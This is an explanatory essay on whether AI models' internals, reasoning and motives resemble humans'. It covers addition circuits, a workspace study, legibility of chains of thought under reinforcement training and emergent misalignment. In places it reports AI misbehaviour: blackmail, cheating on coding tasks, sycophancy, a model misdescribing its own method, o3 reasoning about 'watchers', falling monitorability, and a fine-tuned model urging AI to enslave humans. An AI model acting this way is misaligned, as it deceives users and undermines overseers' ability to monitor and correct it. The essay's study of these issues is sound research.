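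In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures. The SGD network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry doesn't appear until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call this representation fractured, because the network handles symmetry in disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be separate affect each other.

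They showed the practical difference by changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways a person would have no name for. They found the same contrast with images of a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved network for the apple, one weight swings only the stem.

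The SGD network might contain the same orderly features spread across groups of neurons, where looking at single neurons would miss them. To check, Kumar and colleagues re-described each layer by its main directions of variation, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The SGD networks still looked disordered. Networks that used only ReLUs also looked disordered, which rules out the evolved network's unusual mixture of neurons as the cause.

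This comes close to proving premise 4 by example, because the two networks have the same architecture and practically the same loss but work differently. The example also goes further than premise 4, because SGD produced the fractured kind for all three pictures. In terms of the odds formula, either fractured networks fill far more volume than orderly ones, or SGD favours them for some other reason. Nobody measured the volumes, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

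The cause may be optimizing for a fixed target rather than gradient descent itself. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues describe, an evolutionary program tried to reproduce specific Picbreeder pictures without people choosing along the way, and its networks were much more bloated than the originals. The SGD network was likewise trained directly to reproduce the skull, and nothing in that training rewarded discovering symmetry first.

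Findings from a single picture may not apply to language models. A network trained on one picture of a skull gets no examples of a mouth opening, so it gains nothing by learning that mouths can move. Pretraining text contains the same idea in many settings, which could make a single shared mechanism more efficient. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured network, and suggest testing this by training on many skulls. People also chose every ancestor of the evolved skull, which may partly explain why its parts match the features that people notice.

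### Signs of patchwork in language models

Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs of fracture in language models. In three attempts at each question, GPT-3 always counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly as nine things, but always failed with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. If it had one general procedure for adding, the objects shouldn't have mattered. GPT-4 gets both questions right, which might mean that it learned a general procedure or that it learned enough separate ones to handle both. The test was small, and wrong answers are only indirect evidence about what happens inside the model.

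Studies of the networks' internals provide better evidence. One network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and, without instruction, also learned to track the board. Researchers found that it did this with many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares, whereas a person would apply one rule everywhere.

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. Two sets of calculations run side by side:

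1. One estimates the size of the answer. It combines rough values, such as "about 36 plus about 60", and arrives at about 92.
2. The other works out the last digit exactly. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest, so the model answers 95. As long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit is enough to determine the right answer.

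When the researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and 1, 3 and 5 make 9. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add in whatever way helped it predict the next token.

Other models use a method that looks stranger but may be related. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape that circles while moving forwards. To add two numbers, the models combine their positions in a way that resembles adding times on a clock. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so the last digits 6 and 9 sit at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last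 digit of 15.

The interpretability company Goodfire describes a model that uses several such circles in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the answer's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. The circle of ten gives the last digit, as Claude's exact path does, and position along a helix could give the rough size. If so, the studies may describe similar solutions in different ways, although they covered different models.

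None of these is the schoolbook method, so a model can give the right answer and describe a familiar method it did not use. Estimating the size and checking the last digit is something a person might do on purpose, and unlike a memorised list of sums, it works for sums the model has never seen.

Training may also be able to make a network's internals more regular. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) follows up the skull experiment by adding a second loss that encourages regular patterns inside the network. Such a loss would weaken premise 5 for computation, because training would no longer depend only on outputs. It would favour human-like networks only to the extent that regular patterns are also human-like.

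### A workspace for reportable thoughts

The model's wrong account of its own addition raises the question of which parts of its processing it can report. Neuroscientists ask the same question about people. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, outside awareness. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, where the rest of the brain can use them for speech, planning and step-by-step reasoning.

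Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a counterpart in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They began with a tool that identifies which words an internal state disposes the model to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. J_ℓ measures how much a small change in each number at layer ℓ tends to change each number at the last layer. Averaging over a thousand prompts separates a general tendency to output a word from the word's role in a particular sentence. Multiplying an internal state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

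When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. While it counted, "halfway" and "done" ranked highly inside the model, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" also ranked highly.

Gurnee and colleagues selected these representations only because the model could put them into words, but they report that the representations also have other properties that the theory associates with conscious access. The model can hold a concept in these representations on request, use it in reasoning, and apply it to different tasks. When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model still produced fluent text and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This intervention is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it tests what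 the representations do.

In an experiment that points the same way, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in conversations without interruptions. Removing the new representations mostly reversed the improvement, showing that what the model was prepared to say had influenced what it did.

Some structural features also match the theory. The representations act like a workspace only in a middle band of layers, make up a small part of the model's activity, and connect more widely with the model's weights than other representations do. But a transformer has no clearly separate processors competing for access to the workspace, and information passes through its layers once per token, whereas the brain's workspace relies on loops of activity. It is also unclear whether anything in the model resembles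 ignition, the sudden spread of activity in the brain when something enters awareness.

The tool finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss important thoughts that have no such word. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic studying its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the tool but not on the whole theory. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace model of the brain, were among the outside experts who commented at Anthropic's invitation. They mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions, so they influenced the work as well as reviewing it.

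A workspace would be useful to any system that has to pass intermediate results between many parts, so brains and language models could have developed one independently. The workspace might also explain why the model wrongly described how it did the sum. If the two addition paths run outside the workspace, the model can't use them to answer when someone asks how it got 95, so its answer has to come from what it learned about how people add. This explanation is plausible but needs its own test.

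### Whether a brain would pass

The addition circuit and the fractured skull count as evidence that networks are alien only if the brain is tidy and people know how they think. A model's false report of how it reached an answer can't show that it differs from a person, because people also give sincere but wrong explanations of how they reached theirs. Most adults know that 6 and 9 make 15 without knowing how their brains produce the answer.

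People can deliberately follow the schoolbook method, for example on paper, and their account of how they got the answer is then accurate. A language model can do something similar by writing out the steps in order. The fair comparison is between the model's instant answer and a person's, but we have no circuit diagram of a person to compare with Claude's.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting huge numbers of connections until they fit experience, without discovering simple underlying rules. A cubic millimetre of cortex has about 50,000 neurons with roughly 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million in all, about ten times the number of weights in Pythia-31M. With enough varied experience, such a system can handle most new cases because they fall between familiar ones. The paper also argues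 that neuroscientists find neat features in the brain partly because their experiments vary only a few such features.

If they are right, a brain might fail Kumar and colleagues' test too, but nobody can change a person's synapses one by one to see what happens to their idea of a face. Kumar and colleagues do suggest that people learn differently from language models. Children learn arithmetic before calculus and ignore what they aren't ready for, and adults sometimes realise that two ideas are really one and reorganise what they know. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus mixed together, and may develop separate ways of adding for each. This is a reasonable hypothesis about why the internals of people and models would differ, but it isn't a measurement of either.

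Hasson and colleagues' argument also leaves plenty of room for brains and artificial networks to be messy in different ways. They note that the two differ considerably in their wiring, learning rules and objectives, and that the language models of the time learned without actions, sights or social cues.

The likeness is therefore best supported at a coarse level, where language models and people group colours, objects and topics in broadly similar ways. Newer, narrower evidence suggests that they also divide labour similarly between a small amount of reportable content and a large amount of automatic processing. At the level of individual steps, the addition circuit clearly differs from the method people describe, but nobody knows how much it differs from what their brains do. At the level of mechanism, a single pass through a stack of layers is quite unlike the brain's loops.

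This narrows premise 4 but doesn't refute it. Networks that do equally well on human text may have to share many of our categories, but they can still differ in the steps of their computation, as the two skulls did.

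## 2025 and 2026: Whether reinforcement training keeps reasoning readable

A reasoning model's chain of thought is easier to study than its inner computation because anyone can read it. It is also the most direct test of whether reinforcement training makes models' behaviour more or less readable. This training mainly rewards correct answers, and often nothing checks the reasoning. If it weakens a model's tendency to use ordinary language, the reasoning should deteriorate before the answers do, because the answers are still checked.

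### What the reward ignores

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test case because DeepSeek published its training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and put almost no constraints on the reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned a reward r for being correct and for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer. GRPO, the training method, then compared the answers:

A = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

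Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training uses that single number to make every token in an answer more or less likely. A decisive step in the algebra gets the same A as an irrelevant word beside it, and a correct answer gets the same A whether its reasoning is clear English or gibberish.

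The reward doesn't favour gibberish either. A word that has no effect on correctness and appears in only one of the 16 answers has a one-in-four chance of being in a correct answer, which pushes it up by 1.73, and a three-in-four chance of being in a wrong one, which pushes it down by 0.58. These pushes cancel on average but may not in a particular training run, and a useless word that happens to be in correct answers early on will appear in more answers later. Genes that make no difference to survival can spread through a population by chance in a similar way.

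Readability therefore depends on the starting model and on what else the training includes. A KL penalty can help preserve it, but DeepSeek set the coefficient at only 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty could slow a drift in language but couldn't limit how far it went.

### Two languages in one chain of thought

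During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek had left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. The model's chains of thought were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. Other changes were easy to follow. Words that signal self-checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common.

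DeepSeek made two changes for R1, the version it intended for general use. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. During reinforcement training, it then added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The language reward is the fraction of words in the target language, so a response with 900 English words out of 1,000 scores 0.9 if the target is English. DeepSeek added this directly to the accuracy reward. When all 16 answers to a question are correct and in the right format, their rewards differ only in the language score. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives even a small difference a full-sized effect on training.

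To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a model of 7 billion weights with and without it. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent. The reward prevented this, while maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. The remedy therefore sacrificed little performance, at least in one small model. However, the formula depends only on which language each word belongs to, so a chain of thought made of English nonsense would earn the full language reward.

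The remedy was also incomplete, as *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows that R1 still mixes languages. The paper suggests that the mixing may sometimes be useful. Restricting models to reasoning in Latin or Chinese script significantly improved their performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, possibly because models reason better in the languages they know best.

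*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes a similar tendency as a problem. During GRPO training, reasoning reverted to the language that dominated pretraining, and performance in languages with little training text fell drastically. Both studies are evidence against the idea that language mixing is a first step away from human language, since the models moved towards the best-represented part of their pretraining data. However, someone who asks a question in Hindi may still be unable to read the reasoning.

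### Gibberish that depended on the host

Arun Jose reported a more serious loss of readability in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. He gave several models graduate-level science questions from GPQA and had GPT-4o score how illegible their reasoning was. According to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ-32B, often produced illegible text. R1's worst passages mixed scraps of chemistry with unrelated words and characters from several languages.

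Jose also tested whether the unreadable parts helped. When he cut off QwQ's reasoning at the point where it started to become illegible, accuracy fell. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that followed, so the drop doesn't prove that the illegible text helped. In another test, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, he found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness.

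The result for R1 did not survive repetition. R1's weights are public, so various companies run the model for customers, and Jose's requests had gone to a host called Targon. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions, with three answers to each, through a different host called Novita:

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
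| Average illegibility score | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o marked the remaining answers partially correct. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of Novita's. Both hosts seem to have stored the weights with the same precision, so the most likely explanation is that Targon ran the model badly. In that case, the gibberish is weak evidence of what reinforcement training did to R1.

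Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the QwQ results depended less on the host, though he wasn't confident. He also pointed out that unreadable reasoning might help a model somewhat even if readable reasoning would help it more, which the rerun doesn't rule out.

A second attempt to reproduce the R1 result, in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also found no garbled text. The least legible example was a long, hesitant chemistry solution that a patient reader could follow. GPT-4o scored the same text consistently across repeated runs, but other models gave different scores under the same instructions. GPT-4o also tended to give higher illegibility scores to reasoning that switched languages but still made sense, and to reasoning that was merely confused. A high average score can therefore have several different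 causes.

### OpenAI's odd vocabulary

The best evidence of reasoning that departs from ordinary language comes from OpenAI's models. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, analysed the words in these models' chains of thought. The Decoder reports that "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in general web text. Some odd words had fairly stable meanings, such as "watchers", which often referred to human overseers. Others kept changing meaning and appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

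A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post about such language, cites the study's finding that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in web text, so these were not just a few strange transcripts picked for effect. The odd words were also more common on GPQA than in tests for scheming, which means they weren't simply a reaction to being tested for bad behaviour.

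In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked some of this vocabulary through a stage of reinforcement training that OpenAI's o3 went through before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". As training continued, it used these words more often, and more often to mean whatever might be observing or scoring it. Finding these terms took extensive manual reading, because each one looks normal in isolation.

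"Redwood" is a similar case. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seemed to use the word for almost anything to do with safety or testing. In the five tests the researchers focused on, it came up more often than "OpenAI". On the podcast summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen said the model's vocabulary grew sharply during training, shifted with context and never became stable.

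### Shorthand, residue or drift

One explanation is that models invent a shorthand because it helps them think in fewer tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 seems to fit this explanation, since its developers gave a lower reward for longer reasoning. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines the model's attempts at puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the reasoning goes on, the model drops verbs and spaces and shortens the names.

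But the shorthand doesn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. When the post's author wrote out the words of a 92-token passage in full, it came to only 89 tokens. The author argues that the model is copying the way people write hurried notes. The typing errors in its occasional Chinese support this. In one example, the phrase for "also don't know" ends in a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People who type Chinese by sound make that mistake, and the model must have learned it from them.

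The experiments in *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* tried to produce a useful shorthand on purpose. The researchers gave a model of 7 billion weights a token budget and usually calculated the reward like this:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |tokens used − token budget|

With a budget of 50 tokens, a correct answer of 550 tokens would earn 1 − 0.002 × 500 = 0, no more than a wrong answer of exactly 50 tokens. After about 30,000 problems, the model's answers were mostly exactly 50 tokens long, and it had stopped doing useful calculations. Shrinking the budget gradually brought answers down to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent. The reasoning was still generally legible, and the model never developed a working compressed code, though larger models might.

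The strange words may instead be harmless residue. The same researchers produced such words by raising the temperature during training, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 1.5, odds of 1,000 to 1 against a token become 100 to 1. They also rewarded the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. In several runs on school maths problems, a model with 1.5 billion weights produced more and more strange tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose. "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" kept appearing in separate runs. The steps leading to the answer stayed readable between the stretches of nonsense, so the model had apparently learned to ignore the nonsense.

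These training conditions were somewhat artificial, and at a temperature of 1.3 the nonsense mostly disappeared. The experiments still show that useless text can survive reinforcement training if it doesn't interfere with the answer. One commenter, however, expects models to find occasional uses for such text once it is there, since that would earn more reward than never using it.

The remaining explanation is that o3's language drifted because nothing in its training kept it stable, much as the neutral word in the GRPO example can become common by luck. Drift fits the way "watchers" and "scoreboard" gradually took on new meanings. It also fits phrases that repeat the same word, which are hard to explain as shorthand because repetition uses extra tokens.

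In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen says that o3's extreme repetitions came almost entirely from later safety training, which acted directly on the chain of thought, while the changes in meaning came from the earlier training for ability. A single explanation may therefore not cover everything odd about o3, since the repetitions look like residue and the new meanings look more like drift.

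Researchers could tell these explanations apart by editing the reasoning and having the model continue from the edited version. If deleting the odd words doesn't change accuracy, they are residue. If deleting them lowers accuracy but a plain-English paraphrase restores it, the model is using its own words for ordinary ideas. If even a good paraphrase doesn't restore accuracy, the words affect the model's answers in a way that their meaning doesn't explain. Outside researchers can't run this test on o3 because OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning. These researchers have also struggled to find open models that write in the same way.

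### Whether o3 is the exception

Most models' reasoning is much closer to ordinary prose. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist describes o3 as uniquely hard to read and lists models from about ten other families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, whose reasoning is mostly plain English. Some are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement training. If that training naturally produced a private language, o3 should not stand out so much. Later OpenAI models that share o3's vocabulary may have learned it from its reasoning, in which case they aren't independent evidence.

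Schoen replied that other models' reasoning may be readable only because their developers trained it to be. Anthropic applied reinforcement training directly to the reasoning of earlier Claude models, and trained later models starting from text the earlier ones had written. Nostalgebraist objected that an explanation based on training nobody can observe would fit any result, and noted that OpenAI's training on o3's reasoning had made that reasoning somewhat less readable.

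Both objections are fair, which makes R1-Zero the most useful comparison. DeepSeek did not reward or penalize the content of its reasoning, and the text became harder to read, though nostalgebraist considers it much more legible than o3's. Rewarding correct answers can evidently make a model's reasoning less like ordinary language, but in the one large run with a published recipe, it did not make the reasoning unreadable. Longer training could still make it harder to read.

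Measurements from 2026 suggest that newer models' reasoning isn't necessarily more readable. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, quotes Apollo's figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which show that 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5 and 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences and were more common when the model got stuck in repetitive loops. Counting non-Latin tokens would not detect English words used in unusual ways, such as "marinade" and "watchers".

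*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a more practical approach, testing whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's reasoning. This matters for safety because developers may come to rely on weaker models as monitors to save money. Reasoning written in ordinary words can still fail this test if, like many experts' notes, it skips steps that only the stronger model can fill in.

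Even complete and fluent reasoning may not describe the computation behind an answer, as Claude's account of its own addition showed. Rewarding a model for readable text makes the text more readable but does not guarantee that the text describes what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring the model than its predecessors' were, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

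## 2025 and 2026: Whether models have human-like characters and motives

A model can reason in plain English and still have motives unlike any person's. The debate over whether models have such motives still draws on two pictures from late 2022. One shows a language model as a simulator that can produce any number of characters, and the other shows it as a monster holding up a friendly mask.

### The simulator and the shoggoth

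The pseudonymous writer Janus published an essay called *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Janus argued that a pretrained model only continues text, so it is not an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Alignment researchers had mostly imagined those three kinds of AI until then. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten retells the story of a user who asked a pretrained model a question and got a poor answer. The answer improved when the user asked how a very intelligent AI would reply, because the most plausible continuation now came from a cleverer character.

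A shoggoth is a shapeless creature with many eyes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In December 2022, the Twitter user Tetraspace drew two of them. One stood for GPT-3, and the other, which held up a small smiley-face mask, stood for GPT-3 after reinforcement training on human ratings. According to hedonicescalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a recognisable image of something inhuman and incomprehensible. A later version, described in Lambert's *What’s With the Shoggoths?*, labels the creature as pretraining, adds a human face for supervised fine-tuning, and keeps the smiley for reinforcement training.

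In both pictures, most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, but they differ over what remains after reinforcement training. Alexander, who accepted Janus's view, thought that a model punished for simulating bad characters starts simulating good ones, until it plays only the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On this view, there need not be anything behind the character with plans of its own. The shoggoth picture suggests that there is, and that training has only hidden it.

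Alexander also noted that the assistant's claims about itself are poor evidence either way, because a model will call itself a machine learning model or Darth Vader depending on which answer its trainers reward.

In March 2023, a LessWrong user asked whether there was any evidence of a real identity in the model, or whether it might be "just a pile of masks". The essayist Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. That is true, but it shows only that some mechanism produces the masks. A chess program's search routine also produces its moves, and nobody infers from this that the routine has wishes of its own.

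### The case for alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares put the darker view at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, summarised their central argument in a talk that December:

1. Anything like current training will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
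2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if people build superintelligent AI in this way, it will take over and create that world.

Step 1 rests largely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and seeking out sugar and fat helped them do so. Their descendants enjoy ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. Training likewise rewards behaviour, and the drives that produce that behaviour in training may produce quite different behaviour once an AI has more power and options.

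Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that training is more like a person's own learning than like evolution. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably come to condemn it too. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. The human genome has roughly 6 billion bits, and by Hasson and colleagues' figures for cortex, 20 cubic millimetres of brain have that many adjustable connections. The three founded Mechanize, a company that they say critics accuse of helping to destroy the world.

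This weakens the analogy, but a child who learns that lesson already has human drives, such as a wish for approval. If Byrnes is right that a mostly hardwired part of the brain supplies them, upbringing works as predictably as it does partly because evolution gave children those drives. A network starts without them. It has human text instead, which Carlsmith thinks is a real difference from evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have wanted it for its own sake, whereas a pretrained model already represents human ideas of good and bad that training could turn into motives.

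Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the book offers no way to test its theory on existing systems. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence about what is inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

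The book's online appendix lists cases that its authors think an "alien drives" theory predicts. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues respond that all of this is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok named itself after a person.

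That response is hard to reconcile with the title of their essay. If the cases count as evidence for human drives, the alien theory makes predictions that can fail, so it isn't strictly unfalsifiable. Their own theory is also hard to falsify, because human text describes almost every kind of misconduct, and nearly anything a chatbot writes will therefore resemble something a person has done. Evidence can distinguish the two theories only if someone specifies in advance which behaviours should appear together, or which change in training should make them disappear.

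Some readers of the essay objected to the demand for evidence. One argued that people have to reason about a danger that appears only in very capable systems before they can observe it, and that critics dismiss demonstrations in weaker systems as artificial. Another thought alienness was irrelevant, since a single human with superhuman intelligence would also be a serious risk. The second objection weakens both sides' arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares may not need alien motives to reach their conclusion. Barnett and colleagues can't reach theirs just by showing that the motives are human, because they assume that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, morally similar AIs would be too. Many people would dispute that superintelligent humans would be acceptable.

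### Pressures no animal faced

A month before Carlsmith's talk, Karpathy had taken a position between the two in *The space of minds*. He thinks the kind of intelligence a process produces depends more on what the process optimises for than on the hardware or the learning rule. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, among allies and rivals, and this gave them fear, anger, curiosity, and drives for status and power.

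Language models, by contrast, get most of the information that shapes them from imitating human text, so they can take on the manner of any part of it. Reinforcement training then rewards them for solving problems, and Karpathy expects this to instil an urge to guess what the task is and how to collect the reward. Finally, companies compare versions of a chatbot on large numbers of users and keep the ones that people return to most, which he blames for sycophancy. He also suggests that models' abilities are so uneven because, unlike an animal, which may die if it fails at any important task, a model can stay in use despite failures such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

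On this view, models are humanity's first contact with a non-animal intelligence, though a confusing one because they are still shaped by human writing. The view is useful because it leads to rough predictions, such as that models will flatter people and pay attention to how they are scored. The prediction about scoring fits the growing use of words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" in o3's reasoning.

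It is vague about how pressures lead to motives. A model under pressure to win approval could have a new drive for approval, unlike anything in a person, or it could imitate the sort of person who flatters. The two would behave alike with ordinary users but might behave differently elsewhere.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) favour imitation as the explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit many earlier sources for the idea, including Janus. They claim that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, such as real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs, because it is easier to predict what someone writes next with a model of their beliefs and aims. They also claim that later training selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. Users mainly interact with this character,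 so its traits are the best guide to what an AI assistant will do.

They distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces it. It can make sense to ask what the Assistant wants even if it makes no sense to ask what the network wants, just as we can ask what Hamlet wants without attributing wants to the ink on the page.

Some of their evidence is behavioural. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why training would have rewarded either remark, since neither helps with the task, but a system that builds its Assistant out of human characters would naturally make such slips. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful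 not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard goal of runaway AIs in stories and essays.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers can train a separate program to break a network's activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to one kind of content. Features found in a pretrained model mostly still work after later training. When researchers artificially strengthen a feature that responds to sarcastic people in ordinary text, the Assistant becomes sarcastic. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that measures how Assistant-like the current character is. Helpful human professionals are close to the Assistant's end. The same direction exists before any assistant training, so this training seems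 to select a place in an existing range of characters.

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. Features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers might find mostly old features even if the new ones mattered a lot.

According to the model, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, so developers should consider what that character is like. For example, if developers want the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential, rewarding it for claiming to have none should make it somewhat more willing to lie in general, while rewarding it for saying that it can't discuss them should not. Stories about AIs should also affect the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who added more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved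 AIs to the pretraining text and got assistants that behaved correspondingly better or worse.

### Bad code and bad character

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help with ordinary code and received code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including calls for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed beforehand, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

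Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and training on the same flawed code did not cause it either when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a security class.

The persona selection model explains both results by treating each training example as evidence about who is writing. Take three possible characters and some invented probabilities:

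| Character | Probability before training | Chance of an unrequested flaw | After one flawed answer | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 98% | 1% | 54% | under 0.001% |
| Careless novice | 1.9% | 40% | 42% | 37% |
| Malicious expert | 0.1% | 80% | 4% | 63% |

After each flawed answer, a character's new probability is its old one multiplied by the chance that the character would produce that flaw, rescaled so that the probabilities total 100 percent. One flaw mainly suggests carelessness, but a steady run of them suggests malice. If the user asks for a flaw, all three characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the probabilities barely change. Developers now use this effect deliberately in inoculation prompting, which rewrites training prompts so that an undesirable answer looks like obedience and is only weak evidence about the character who gave it.

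If the calculation were taken literally, however, the malicious expert would have practically all the probability after 6,000 flawed answers, and nearly every reply would be malicious instead of one in five. A fourth character, who writes bad code but is otherwise pleasant, also fits the training data perfectly. The results suggest that training leaves a mixture of such possibilities, or strengthens certain tendencies without settling on one consistent person. Marks and colleagues agree that treating fine-tuning purely as an update of probabilities is too strong.

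Evidence from inside the model supports the general picture. Wang and colleagues found features in GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, which they named "toxic persona", is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Misaligned answers became more common when they strengthened this feature and less common when they suppressed it.

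Both sides can cite this result. People who expect alien motives can point out that training produced something nobody had asked for. The examples contained no violence or politics, yet the model expressed ambitions to rule, which fits the book's warning that there is no simple relation between what developers train and which preferences develop. People who expect human-like motives can point to the kind of ambitions that appeared. The model answered like a film villain, and in most stories a character who secretly sabotages other people's code is a villain in other ways too.

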